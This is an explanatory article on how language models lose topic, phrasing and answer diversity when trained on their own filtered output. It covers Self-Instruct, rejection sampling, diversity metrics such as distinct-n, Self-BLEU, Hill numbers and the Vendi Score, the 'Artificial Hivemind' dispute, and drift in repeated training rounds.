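# Diversity loss in self-generated instruction and response data

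## How a language model writes its own training data

Diversity loss in self-generated data is a fall in the range of topics, phrasings and answers that a language model produces after training on its own text. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers train it first on a huge body of existing text, then on a far smaller set of examples that show how to respond to requests. Models now write many of those examples themselves. A filter, which is any rule or model that decides which examples to keep, removes the bad ones, and developers train the model on the rest. Each cycle of generating, filtering and training is called a round, and developers often run another round with the improved model. Accuracy often rises over the first few rounds while variety falls.

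### Instructions, responses and the cost of writing them

The first stage of training produces a base model, which only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then kept writing about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

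Three methods turn such a model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. Preference optimisation uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its direct form (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, without a separate scoring model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose solutions a program can check, and makes the successful attempts more probable.

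In the early systems, people wrote both the instructions and the responses. Models now do much of this writing, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human judgement of which of two responses is better at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for the same judgement from a model. Writing a response takes longer than comparing two. Datasets have also grown, from roughly 10 million tokens in Alpaca, a well-known dataset of 2023, to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning. Lambert also thinks models now write better responses than most people can provide at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Human effort has moved towards writing prompts and difficult tasks.

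A developer can also use responses from another developer's model. NVIDIA did this for much of the fine-tuning data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where DeepSeek models answered the mathematics problems, GLM-5 answered the chat prompts and GPT-OSS-120B answered the competitive programming problems. Data are self-generated only if the model being trained, or an earlier version of it, wrote them.

Some evidence suggests that a model learns better from its own answers than from a person's. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two copies of Google's PaLM 2-L on about 5,000 competition mathematics questions, one with a human-written solution to each question and the other with a correct model-written solution. The second copy scored higher. Singh and colleagues guess that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would have written anyway. *From Verifiable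 Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports a similar gain on open-ended writing. Training on 10,000 responses sampled from the same model after reinforcement learning beat training on 10,000 standard responses by 2.5 points on average, but did not match training on the full standard set of 100,000.

### Self-Instruct: the model writes the questions too

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, asked whether a base model could write the instructions as well as the responses. They used GPT-3, which is long obsolete, but developers still use the same design to generate large sets of prompts from a few human-written ones.

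Self-Instruct starts with 175 seed tasks that its authors and their labmates wrote. Each task has one instruction and one instance, which is an input paired with its output. For the instruction "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input is a list of numbers and the output is the sorted list. Some instructions, such as a request for an essay on school safety, need no input.

The seed tasks went into a pool. At every step, a script drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated at earlier steps. The two generated instructions were there to promote diversity. The script numbered the eight instructions Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and left Task 9 blank. GPT-3 then continued the list, going no further than Task 15.

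Wang and colleagues then used a second prompt to have GPT-3 identify which new instructions were classification tasks, meaning tasks whose answer comes from a small fixed set of labels. These tasks needed separate handling because when GPT-3 wrote an input first and labelled it afterwards, the inputs leaned towards one label. When asked for examples of grammar error detection, for instance, it usually produced grammatical sentences, which narrowed the data within a single task. To counter this, the researchers had GPT-3 list the possible labels for each classification task and then write an input to fit each label. For other tasks, it still wrote the input before the output. Wang and colleagues nevertheless include the difficulty of getting balanced labels among the method's limitations.

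The pipeline then filtered the generated data, without checking whether the outputs were correct. It rejected instructions whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool, and those that mentioned images, pictures or graphs, which GPT-3 could not handle. It also dropped duplicate instances, instances that paired the same input with different outputs, instructions that were too long or too short, and outputs that merely repeated the input.

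What survived was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, for about $600 in fees to OpenAI. One of the authors then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each:

| Part checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Instruction: sets a task that makes sense | 92% |
| Input: suits the instruction | 79% |
| Output: answers the task acceptably | 58% |
| All three together | 54% |

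The last figure comes from one annotator and 200 items, so it could easily be off by several points. Still, it is clear enough that GPT-3 was good at inventing tasks but poor at doing them.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on all of it, errors included. On 119 unseen language tasks, its score, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An OpenAI model trained with human annotations and private user data scored 40.8. The errors still hurt GPT-3, which did 10% better in human ratings when trained on outputs that a stronger OpenAI model had rewritten. The ratings also nearly stopped improving beyond 16,000 instructions. The later instructions may have repeated the earlier ones, or the faulty outputs may have held the model back, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

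Self-Instruct is a single round by the definition above. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed while the pool grew, so its earlier output could influence its later output only through the two model-written examples among the eight in each prompt.

### Sampling responses and keeping the good ones

Most later pipelines keep the same broad outline. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe the common pattern as collecting a large set of prompts and sampled responses, then filtering out the low-quality ones. They add that most of the generated text is discarded.

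For mathematics, code and much ordinary chat, developers use a fixed set of prompts and the model writes only the responses. Lambert describes the procedure, which is usually called rejection sampling. The model generates several responses to each prompt (successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more), and developers score them all and fine-tune on the best.

Sampling several responses is only useful if they differ, and two settings control how much they differ. Temperature, T, divides the model's raw score z for each token before the scores become probabilities, so token i has probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Top-p limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities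 add up to at least p. Lambert says temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 are common for rejection sampling. Self-Instruct used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.5 to write instructions, and a temperature of zero to write instances.

The check depends on the task. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Such a check is objective and takes little compute, but Havrilla and colleagues point out that it ignores the intermediate steps, so it accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Where no single answer is right, a reward model (a model trained to score responses) or a general-purpose model judges the response, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some of its ten items are hard rules requiring exactly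 five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while others are looser, such as clear organisation.

The rule for choosing among scored responses also affects which prompts the training set covers. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives five examples, one per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall also gives five examples, but two are for the third prompt and none are for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6.

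Singh and colleagues addressed a related imbalance in their own loop, ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. Easy problems yield many more correct solutions than hard ones, so the team kept at most ten per problem. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is the problem, y is a sampled solution, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that solution, and r is its reward. Since r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, wrong solutions contribute nothing to the sum, and training reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions.

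*daVinci-Agency* (2026) shows how much the filter contributes by comparing two versions of the model GLM-4.6, each fine-tuned on 1,181 examples of the model's own attempts at long, multi-step tasks. The version trained on unfiltered attempts averaged 0.205 across the benchmarks, well below the original model, while the version trained on filtered attempts averaged 0.421, slightly above the original.

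### One pass or many rounds

Some developers run the loop once. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a frozen model sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts that asked it to reorder a list of items. For each prompt, a verifier kept only the first response that put the correct item on top. Only 1,912 prompts had such a response. The remaining prompts, roughly two thirds of the total and the hardest for the model, dropped out of the training data.

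Other methods repeat the process, sampling each new batch from the model trained on the previous one. This helped ReST-EM in mathematics, where three rounds reached 41.9% on the test problems, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round and the second made the results worse, which Singh and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting to the smaller set of problems.

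When training runs for more than one round, the developer must decide which weights to train in each round. ReST-EM uses the latest model to write the data but always fine-tunes the base model on it. Its predecessor, ReST, continued from the previous round's model. The two methods did about equally well on the programming problems they trained on, but restarting from the base model carried over much better to a separate programming benchmark. Recent recipes also restart. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, the developers sampled four answers per query from a version trained by reinforcement learning, filtered them down to about a million examples, and used these to retrain the clean pre-training checkpoint. Their filter favoured queries whose sampled answers agreed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chat system that regularly refreshes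 its data from user conversations. Its developers fine-tune the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint on responses selected by a reward model, then apply DPO.

The other decision is whether to keep the old data. ReST-EM replaces it, so each round trains only on the newest batch. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps all earlier data, including the human-written set, and each round adds 500 instructions whose answers an outside model has verified. If a round produces no examples of a rare kind of task, replacing the old data leaves that kind out of the next training run, while keeping the old data retains the earlier examples.

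Large developers now combine several of these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes first training a separate specialist for each domain. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Rule-based checks score the attempts where an answer is easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers supply rubrics, and the model that wrote the response also grades it. Reinforcement learning trains both its writing and its grading, and DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. The developers then use the specialists, more than ten of them, to train a single final model. The final model writes every response used at this stage, and no filter discards any of them. At each point in the text, the relevant specialist gives its own probabilities for the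 next token, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards them.

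## What diversity means and how it is measured

A dataset can gain one kind of diversity while it loses another. Topic diversity is the range of subjects and tasks, from tax law to sorting lists. Style diversity is the range of wordings, lengths and layouts. Answer diversity is the range of claims, recommendations and conclusions in the responses. If a model gives everyone the same advice about insomnia but words it differently each time, its responses have plenty of style diversity and almost no answer diversity.

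### Kinds of diversity and some hard cases

The result also depends on which texts a researcher compares. Within-prompt diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Across-prompt diversity is how much the items of a whole dataset differ in topic, task and form. If a model has one fixed answer to each of 10,000 varied questions, its across-prompt diversity is high and its within-prompt diversity is zero. Self-Instruct depends on across-prompt diversity, while rejection sampling depends on within-prompt diversity.

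With enough synonyms, a thousand paraphrases of one question can share few phrases, yet a model trained on them practises a single task. Such a set is diverse in form but not in content. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, built a test around this distinction. Crowd workers read a context and wrote a set of responses to it. They varied the content in some sets and kept it much the same in others, but always tried to use different words and phrases. Only a score that measures content, rather than wording alone, should separate the two groups of sets.

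Diversity of phrasing can rise while diversity of meaning falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open language model, with a version trained to reason before answering, largely on output from two other models. They sampled sixteen stories per writing prompt from each. The reasoning model scored higher than the base model for varied phrasing (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for varied meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Measuring only phrasing would therefore have shown a large gain in diversity.

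Wrong answers can also inflate a diversity score. Suppose a model attempts one arithmetic problem sixteen times, gets it right four times and makes twelve different mistakes, giving thirteen distinct answers. If training then makes the model right every time, the count falls to one, but nothing useful has been lost. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compute diversity over the correct outputs alone. The problem is worse for open-ended text, where no program can pick out the correct outputs. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random collection of unrelated sentences can look very diverse in both form and content, so a diversity score needs a quality score beside it.

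Each of these kinds of diversity has three components. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Ecologists call the first two richness and evenness. If each text counts as its own category, three soup recipes have the same variety and balance as a soup recipe, a lease and a geometry proof, but much less disparity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) takes this division from Stirling, who proposed it in 2007 after comparing definitions from ecology, economics and the study of science and technology.

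### Scores based on wording

The simplest score is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

The sentence "the dog chased the cat and the cat chased the dog" has eleven words, of which five are different, so its distinct-1 is 5/11, or 0.45. It has ten pairs of adjacent words, of which seven are different, so its distinct-2 is 0.7. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced these scores in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, while trying to stop chatbots from answering almost everything with safe remarks such as "I don't know".

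Self-BLEU compares whole texts. BLEU is a score from machine translation for the overlap of n-grams between a text and one or more reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for comparing text generators, introduced a version in which the rest of the dataset is the reference:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ BLEU(s, S without s), summed over every text s in the set S.

A low value means the set is diverse. The metric compares every text with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, reaching about 100 million at 10,000 texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes this growth as prohibitive for large collections.

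Published Self-BLEU values are hard to compare. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that there is no standard implementation and that the versions in different papers give very different results. The original code seems to include each text among its own references, perhaps by mistake, which makes the values very high. The values also depend on the maximum n-gram length. In *Texygen*, the same model scored 0.92 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.41 with n-grams of up to five.

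The compression ratio is the size of a dataset divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high ratio means low diversity. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) found that this ratio captures much the same information as n-gram overlap scores, which take much longer to compute. They recommend reporting it together with Self-BLEU and the repetition of long n-grams across texts, because the three measures correlate only weakly with each other.

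All of these scores fail on the thousand paraphrases, since different words for the same thing count as different.

### Scores based on meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, in effect a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and places texts with similar meanings close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two points lie in the same direction from the origin and 0 when their directions are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance d. The most common diversity score built on embeddings is the average distance over all pairs of n texts:

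mean pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over every pair i, j.

Papers use several names for the same diversity calculation and sometimes use one name for different calculations. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) counted more than 40 measures under more than 60 names in 167 papers.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that the mean pairwise distance hardly changes once a set is fairly diverse. If a large set divides evenly into k groups, with distance 0 within a group and 1 between groups, the mean is about 1 − 1/k. That is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. A dataset could therefore lose half its topics, going from a hundred to fifty, and its score would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98.

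Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures, including mean pairwise distance, on datasets of 10,000 items in which only one component of diversity changed at a time. To test variety, for instance, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50 and checked whether each score went up. Some datasets were simulated points and others were real Wikipedia texts, with topics as the categories. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three components. Graph entropy, which is computed from a network built over the embeddings, performed best overall. The measures had the most trouble detecting changes in disparity, and they did worse on real text than on simulated points.

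### Effective numbers

When items fall into clear kinds, such as final answers to a problem, a family of measures from ecology gives more interpretable results. Let pᵢ be the share of the items that belong to kind i. The effective number of kinds, or Hill number, of order q is

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The Hill number D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), where pᵢ is the share of kind i, is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same score. A higher order q gives common kinds more weight. At order 0 every kind present counts the same, so D(0) is richness, the number of kinds. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), the exponential of Shannon entropy. At order 2 it is 1 / Σ pᵢ², where the sum is the chance that two random draws are of the same kind. As q goes to infinity, only the most common kind matters, and the result is 1 divided by its share.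 The logarithm of D(q) is the Rényi entropy of the same order, so papers that report Rényi entropies or Hill numbers use the same family of measures.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times:

| How the eight answers split | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-1-1-1 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4-4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the 5-1-1-1 case, the shares are 0.625 and three times 0.125. Their squares add up to 0.4375, and 1/0.4375 is 2.3. The 2-2-2-2 split is at least as diverse as the others at every order. The 5-1-1-1 split is more diverse than 4-4 up to order 2, but less diverse at order infinity because one answer takes five of the eight places. A loop that keeps producing a few rare answers while one answer takes over can therefore look diverse at order 0 and much less diverse at order infinity. The opposite also happens.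 *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that GPT-2's vocabulary shrank over nine rounds of training on its own text while its use of the remaining words became more even, and gives this as a reason to report several orders.

Often there are no clear kinds. Two essays may be neither the same nor wholly different. The Vendi Score of Friedman and Dieng extends the effective number to such cases. The user first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and puts the similarities of all n items into an n-by-n matrix K. The score comes from the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, which are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares:

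Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

With two items of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the items are unrelated (s = 0), 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical (s = 1). For the 5-1-1-1 answers, with similarity 1 between equal answers and 0 between different ones, the score is 2.9, the same as the effective number of order 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other orders.

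Unlike the mean distance, the Vendi Score doubles when the number of unrelated groups doubles. Calculating it exactly for n items takes time proportional to n³ with arbitrary similarities, but d²n with d-dimensional embeddings, which is manageable for large datasets. The score measures only the spread of a set, and Friedman and Dieng say it should be used alongside a measure of quality.

### Length, sample size, embeddings and baselines

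Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep repeating common words and introduce new ones less often. Long responses can therefore score as less diverse than short ones when nothing else has changed. Counts of different words rise with length, so they can make long responses look more diverse. When Srivastava compared GPT-2 before and after its nine rounds, the later model used 24% fewer different words in the first 13,000 words of text, and 43% fewer over the longest length available for both texts. Because the measured loss of vocabulary depends on how much text is compared, it means little unless the researcher states that amount.

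Equal sample sizes are a sensible precaution, but they can still understate the difference in diversity between two models. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the diversity of factual claims with the order-1 effective number, explains why. Suppose model A has 10 equally likely claims about a topic, model B has 1,000, and a researcher draws 100 claims from each. The sample from A will almost certainly contain all 10 claims, while the sample from B will contain about 95 different ones, so B looks about ten times as diverse as A when it is a hundred times as diverse. The remedy is to compare samples with equal coverage, which is the share of a model's total probability that belongs to claims in the sample. The 100 draws from B cover about 10% of its probability, as does a single draw from A, so the comparison becomes about 95 claims to 1, which is close to the true ratio.

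This error makes the difference in diversity between a broad model and a narrow one look smaller than it is. In a training loop, it understates the narrowing, because a modest sample misses many of the early model's rare answers, while the later model has fewer to miss.

An embedding-based diversity score also depends on the embedding model. Different models capture different aspects of text, such as meaning or style, and the score reflects only the differences that the chosen model encodes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of programs, they added a second embedding model made for code. The choice of model does not always change the outcome. The main results in the dispute below held for embedding models from both OpenAI and Google.

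Finally, a diversity score needs a baseline. A mean similarity of 0.8 might be worryingly high or quite normal. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares continuations by open models with those in their training data. The models' continuations were less diverse in all three model families and with every sampling method. Many studies have no such baseline, and one of the best-known results in the field has been criticized for lacking one.

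### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how repetitive models are on real open-ended requests. From chatbot logs, they collected 26,000 queries with no single right answer, such as a request for a blurb to introduce an invented religion. They gave 100 queries to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per query from each. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses to different queries typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

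Different models also gave similar responses. For each query, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models and selected the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from a single model if every model had its own way of answering. Some responses from different models were identical. With min-p, a sampling method meant to produce more varied text, 81% of pairs of responses to the same query still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8.

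The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). It matters for synthetic data because developers who worry about narrow output from one model often mix in output from others. If the models produce largely similar output, mixing adds less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept most of these measurements but dispute what they mean. They mainly object to the use of answers to different queries as the baseline. Such answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so they are much further apart than two answers any competent writer would give to the same query. They argue that the useful comparison is between answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as "time is a river"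 and "time is a thief".

Schaeffer and colleagues used responses from 43 models, provided by Jiang and colleagues, to find pairs that answer the same query with different ideas. For 15 queries, the language model Claude Fable 5 read the responses and assigned each to one core idea. For 50 queries, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings, and Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs from different groups. The median similarity was 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second, compared with 0.11 for answers to different queries.

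| Pairs of responses to the same query | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by embedding | 61% | 32% |

A similarity above 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Other scores built on embeddings have the same limitation. Four different ideas with a pairwise similarity of 0.7 have a Vendi Score of only 2.2, although a person would count four.

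In the table, ordinary pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline may also be too high, because it comes from model responses. If all models write in a similar style, that style raises the similarity between different ideas too. Only human answers to the same queries could show how much of the similarity is peculiar to models, and neither team has them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it when they suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written. They also point out that in Tevet and Berant's test, embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of content but still did worse than human raters.

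Schaeffer and colleagues also challenge the paper's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported two main clusters of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 note what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In the 43 models' original responses, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So weaving was not a second main cluster, and the responses were, if anything, more concentrated on rivers than the original description suggested. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the weaver cluster secondary.

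Schaeffer and colleagues calculate an order-1 effective number of 6.23 metaphors for those 750 responses. But some responses were menus that offered several metaphors, and most of these menus came from five of the models. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number is 1.86. The result therefore changes more than threefold depending on how menus are treated.

Whether time is a typical topic also depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics, including love, hope and the Internet. Time was the least diverse by the average similarity of each model's responses, but among the most diverse by measures of how many independent directions the embeddings spread in. This is because the responses sit close together around the river, and their small differences point in many directions.

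The 50 most similar responses come from eight models, whereas 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22. If the models were completely distinct, the number would be 1, and eight is closer to 1 than to 22. No one has worked out what number to expect from 25 independent writers answering the same query.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. In the version that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on the 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would choose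 and then do something else.

All five rewordings raised diversity as measured by embeddings. The poet prompt raised it most, increasing the effective rank, a relative of the Vendi Score, from 44 to 120 for all models' responses together and from 17 to 29 for a single model's. The number of ideas hardly changed. When a language model sorted the responses by core idea, the effective number per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily produce. The most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable responses to about 35%, but the labelling model could not classify about 40% of the responses to the strongest rewordings, twice the share for the plain request. No one checked whether the new metaphors were any good. The experiment shows that a simple change of prompt can greatly increase an embedding score without clearly producing more ideas, which is a reason for caution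 when using such a score to judge a countermeasure.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a similarity threshold of 0.8 cannot establish a hivemind, though their own count of rivers strongly suggests heavy concentration. It is still unknown whether people would be much more original. The missing human baseline matters less for research on self-generated data, because a researcher can give a model the same prompts before and after a round of training. The similarity that comes from answering the same prompt is then present in both sets of responses. The comparison can still mislead, because similarity rises if training makes the style more uniform, even when the ideas stay as varied as before.

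### Whether diversity scores predict the quality of the trained model

Diversity scores are useful to a developer mainly if they indicate which dataset will train a better model. Scores based on wording do this poorly. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that datasets that trained good models and datasets that trained poor ones had similar lexical diversity. It also found that each score tends to favour datasets selected by its own criterion, so a high score on data chosen to maximise that score is very little evidence that the data will train a better model.

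Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, ran a larger comparison. They collected 117,000 instructions from public sources and had a single model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 tuned by NVIDIA, write new responses to all of them. From this pool they selected many subsets of 10,000 examples that varied in diversity. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each subset and had the NVIDIA model compare each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on a random subset. Then they correlated each subset's diversity score with the score of the model trained on it.

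For instructions, Self-BLEU had the strongest correlation with model scores, at 0.42, which leaves over 80% of the variation in those scores unexplained. Li, Li and colleagues take the result as support for varied instructions, but Self-BLEU goes down as variety goes up, so unless they reversed the scale, a positive correlation would link higher scores to more repetitive instructions. They make a similar slip in their list of measures, where they present a high compression ratio as a sign of diversity.

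For responses, average length, which is hardly a measure of diversity, had the strongest correlation, at 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the entropy of the token distribution. To test whether length explained the other correlations, Li, Li and colleagues built datasets in which the responses averaged about 500 tokens and varied only in how many different mid-frequency tokens they contained. More token variety still went with better models, so length does not account for the whole effect.

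The kind of diversity mattered too. From the least to the most varied dataset, the model's score rose by about 5 points when the variety was in response tokens, rose by about 2 when it was in instruction topics, and fell by about 5 when it was in instruction tokens. In all these results, the model that judged the answers had also written the training responses, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. Li, Li and colleagues report that its verdict was the opposite of another judge's, GPT-4 Turbo, in only 8% of cases.

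Su and colleagues caution more generally that even a strong correlation with model performance does not show that a score measures diversity, because the score may reflect something else that improves performance, as length evidently does here. Controlling diversity directly avoids this problem.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, did so with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with about 7,500 for training. They gave GPT-4.1 between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems as seed tasks and had it write variants of each until the new dataset was about as large as the original training set. At 0.1%, the dataset has about a thousand variants of each of roughly seven problems, which is close to the thousand paraphrases of one question. GPT-5 models wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each of the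 seven datasets.

Their two scores compare a dataset with a reference set. Let N be the average distance from an item to the nearest reference item. Let W be the average distance when the items must spread over the whole reference set in the right proportions, matched as cheaply as possible. Let κ be the average distance between two random reference items. Then

fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ).

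Suppose the reference is half algebra and half geometry, with distance 0 within a subject and 1 between the subjects, so that κ is 0.5. A dataset of only algebra has N = 0, because every item has a perfect match in the reference. But half of the items would have to move to geometry to match the reference's proportions, so W = 0.5. The dataset's fidelity is 1 and its diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37. A dataset split equally between the two subjects scores 1 on both.

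For the seven synthetic datasets, the correlation between diversity and the trained model's accuracy on the GSM8K test was 0.97. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.67, which is not statistically significant with seven datasets. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because the datasets were designed to differ only in the number of seed tasks. Accuracy rose with that number, so any score that also rose with it would correlate strongly with accuracy. In the collection used by Li, Li and colleagues, topics, wording and length varied together, and no score had a correlation close to 0.97.

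The experiment is more convincing as evidence that narrow data does harm, because the number of different problems changed while the amount of data barely did. A model trained on synthetic variants of the whole training set beat one trained on the original human-written problems, so machine-written text does not explain the worse results from the narrow datasets. The experiment also shows that the score can detect a kind of narrowing that a simple count of topics would miss, because standard clustering algorithms found no clear groups in the embeddings of these problems. However, the models that wrote the data were much stronger than the small model trained on it, so the result may not fully carry over to a model that trains on its own output.

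## Why repeated training on filtered output narrows a model

Even without a filter, a model can lose variety through drift, because each round trains on a finite sample that may not include rare kinds of text. A filter adds selection, the loss of kinds of text that it accepts less often. If the filter relies on the model's own confidence, repeated training makes outputs the model already found likely even more likely, which researchers call sharpening. Real loops usually combine these causes, but they differ mathematically and have different remedies.

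### Drift: losing rare answers by chance

If a model uses a particular method in 5% of its solutions to a problem, the chance that 16 samples contain no example of that method is 0.95^16, or 44%. If the next model exactly copies the proportions in such a sample, it can never produce the method again. Nothing in the process disfavours the method. Its average share over many repetitions is still 5%, because the runs in which its share grows offset the runs in which it disappears.

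In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated how fast variety disappears in this setting. They treat a language model as a table of frequencies, where the probability of each next token in a given context is its share of the training sample. Each round draws N samples from the current table and computes a new table from them. The same mathematics applies if the entries are kinds of answer rather than tokens.

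The result follows from comparing two random draws from the new table. Each draw amounts to picking one of the N samples. With probability 1/N both pick the same sample, so they agree. Otherwise they pick two different samples, which are independent draws from the old table and differ as often as any two such draws. Each round therefore multiplies the expected chance of a difference by (1 − 1/N), and after m rounds

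expected chance that two draws differ = (1 − 1/N)^m × starting chance.

The chance that two random draws are of different types is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which uses the same sum as the order-2 effective number. With 16 samples per round, this chance falls by half after about 11 rounds. With 10,000 samples, five rounds reduce it by only 0.05%.

If the process continues long enough, only one kind remains. Seddik and colleagues prove that the average time this takes grows at least in proportion to N and at most with N², and their simulations suggest it is closer to N. The chance that a given kind survives equals its starting share, so the method that starts at 5% takes over in 5% of runs. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, identifies this as the Wright–Fisher process of population genetics, in which rare gene variants disappear from a small population even when they are no worse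 than the others.

Complete takeover would take a very long time with a large dataset. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives a figure of around a million rounds for a simple word-sequence model fitted to Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper's own results are about how many different symbols remain after each round, and that number starts to fall much sooner.

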